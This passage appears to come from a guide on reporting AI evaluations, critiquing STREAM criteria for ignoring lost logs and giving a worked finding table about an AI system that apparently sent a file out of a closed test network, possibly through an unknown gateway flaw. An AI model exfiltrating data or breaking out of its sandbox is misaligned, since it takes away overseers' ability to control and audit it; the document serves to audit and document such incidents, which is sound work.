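STREAM also sensibly allows a developer to leave dangerous details out of the public report if it shows them to an independent body and publishes that body's statement. This works for logs that exist but are too sensitive to release. None of the STREAM criteria covers lost logs, so a report could satisfy all of them without disclosing that a quarter of the runs left no record. Evaluators should also report how many runs they started, how many have complete logs and why each of the other logs is missing or incomplete.

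### A finding for the missing forty minutes

The worksheet in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* is a good model for writing up an incomplete case, because it lists who wrote each record and what remains out of reach. Its verdict on the five-hour log alone would be "undecidable". For a decision about safeguards, the team also needs to state probabilities, so its finding might read:

| Field | Entry |
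|---|---|
| Claims | (1) The AI system sent a file out of the closed test network. (2) It did so by exploiting an unknown flaw in the gateway. |
| Surviving records and their writers | Transcript of the first five hours, written by the harness. The file, held by the outside server's administrator. A connection record written by the outside server, showing that the file came from the test machine ten minutes after the log stopped. A note by the operator on shift. A closing summary by the AI system, saved in the team's chat channel. |
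| Gap | The last forty minutes of the transcript, the final submission and its grading. Cause of the loss unknown. The team has not yet obtained the gateway's records or questioned the rest of the shift. |
| Interests | The team set up the network, so a leftover password or an open connection would be its own mistake. |
| Confidence | Claim 1: 97%. Claim 2: 24%. A colleague who considers break-outs rarer gives 75% and 19%. All four figures are judgements, not measurements. |
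| Decisions | Keep the system off the network and add safeguards now. Tell the outside server's owner that the system probably sent the file. Make no public claim that it did or did not exploit an unknown flaw. |
| What would change the finding | If the gateway recorded a login with the administrator's password, claim 2 becomes much less likely. If it recorded data passing through without a login, claim 2 becomes more likely. If the operator had read the system's summary before writing the note, claim 1 falls to 90%. If a colleague remembers opening a connection that night, both claims become much less likely. |
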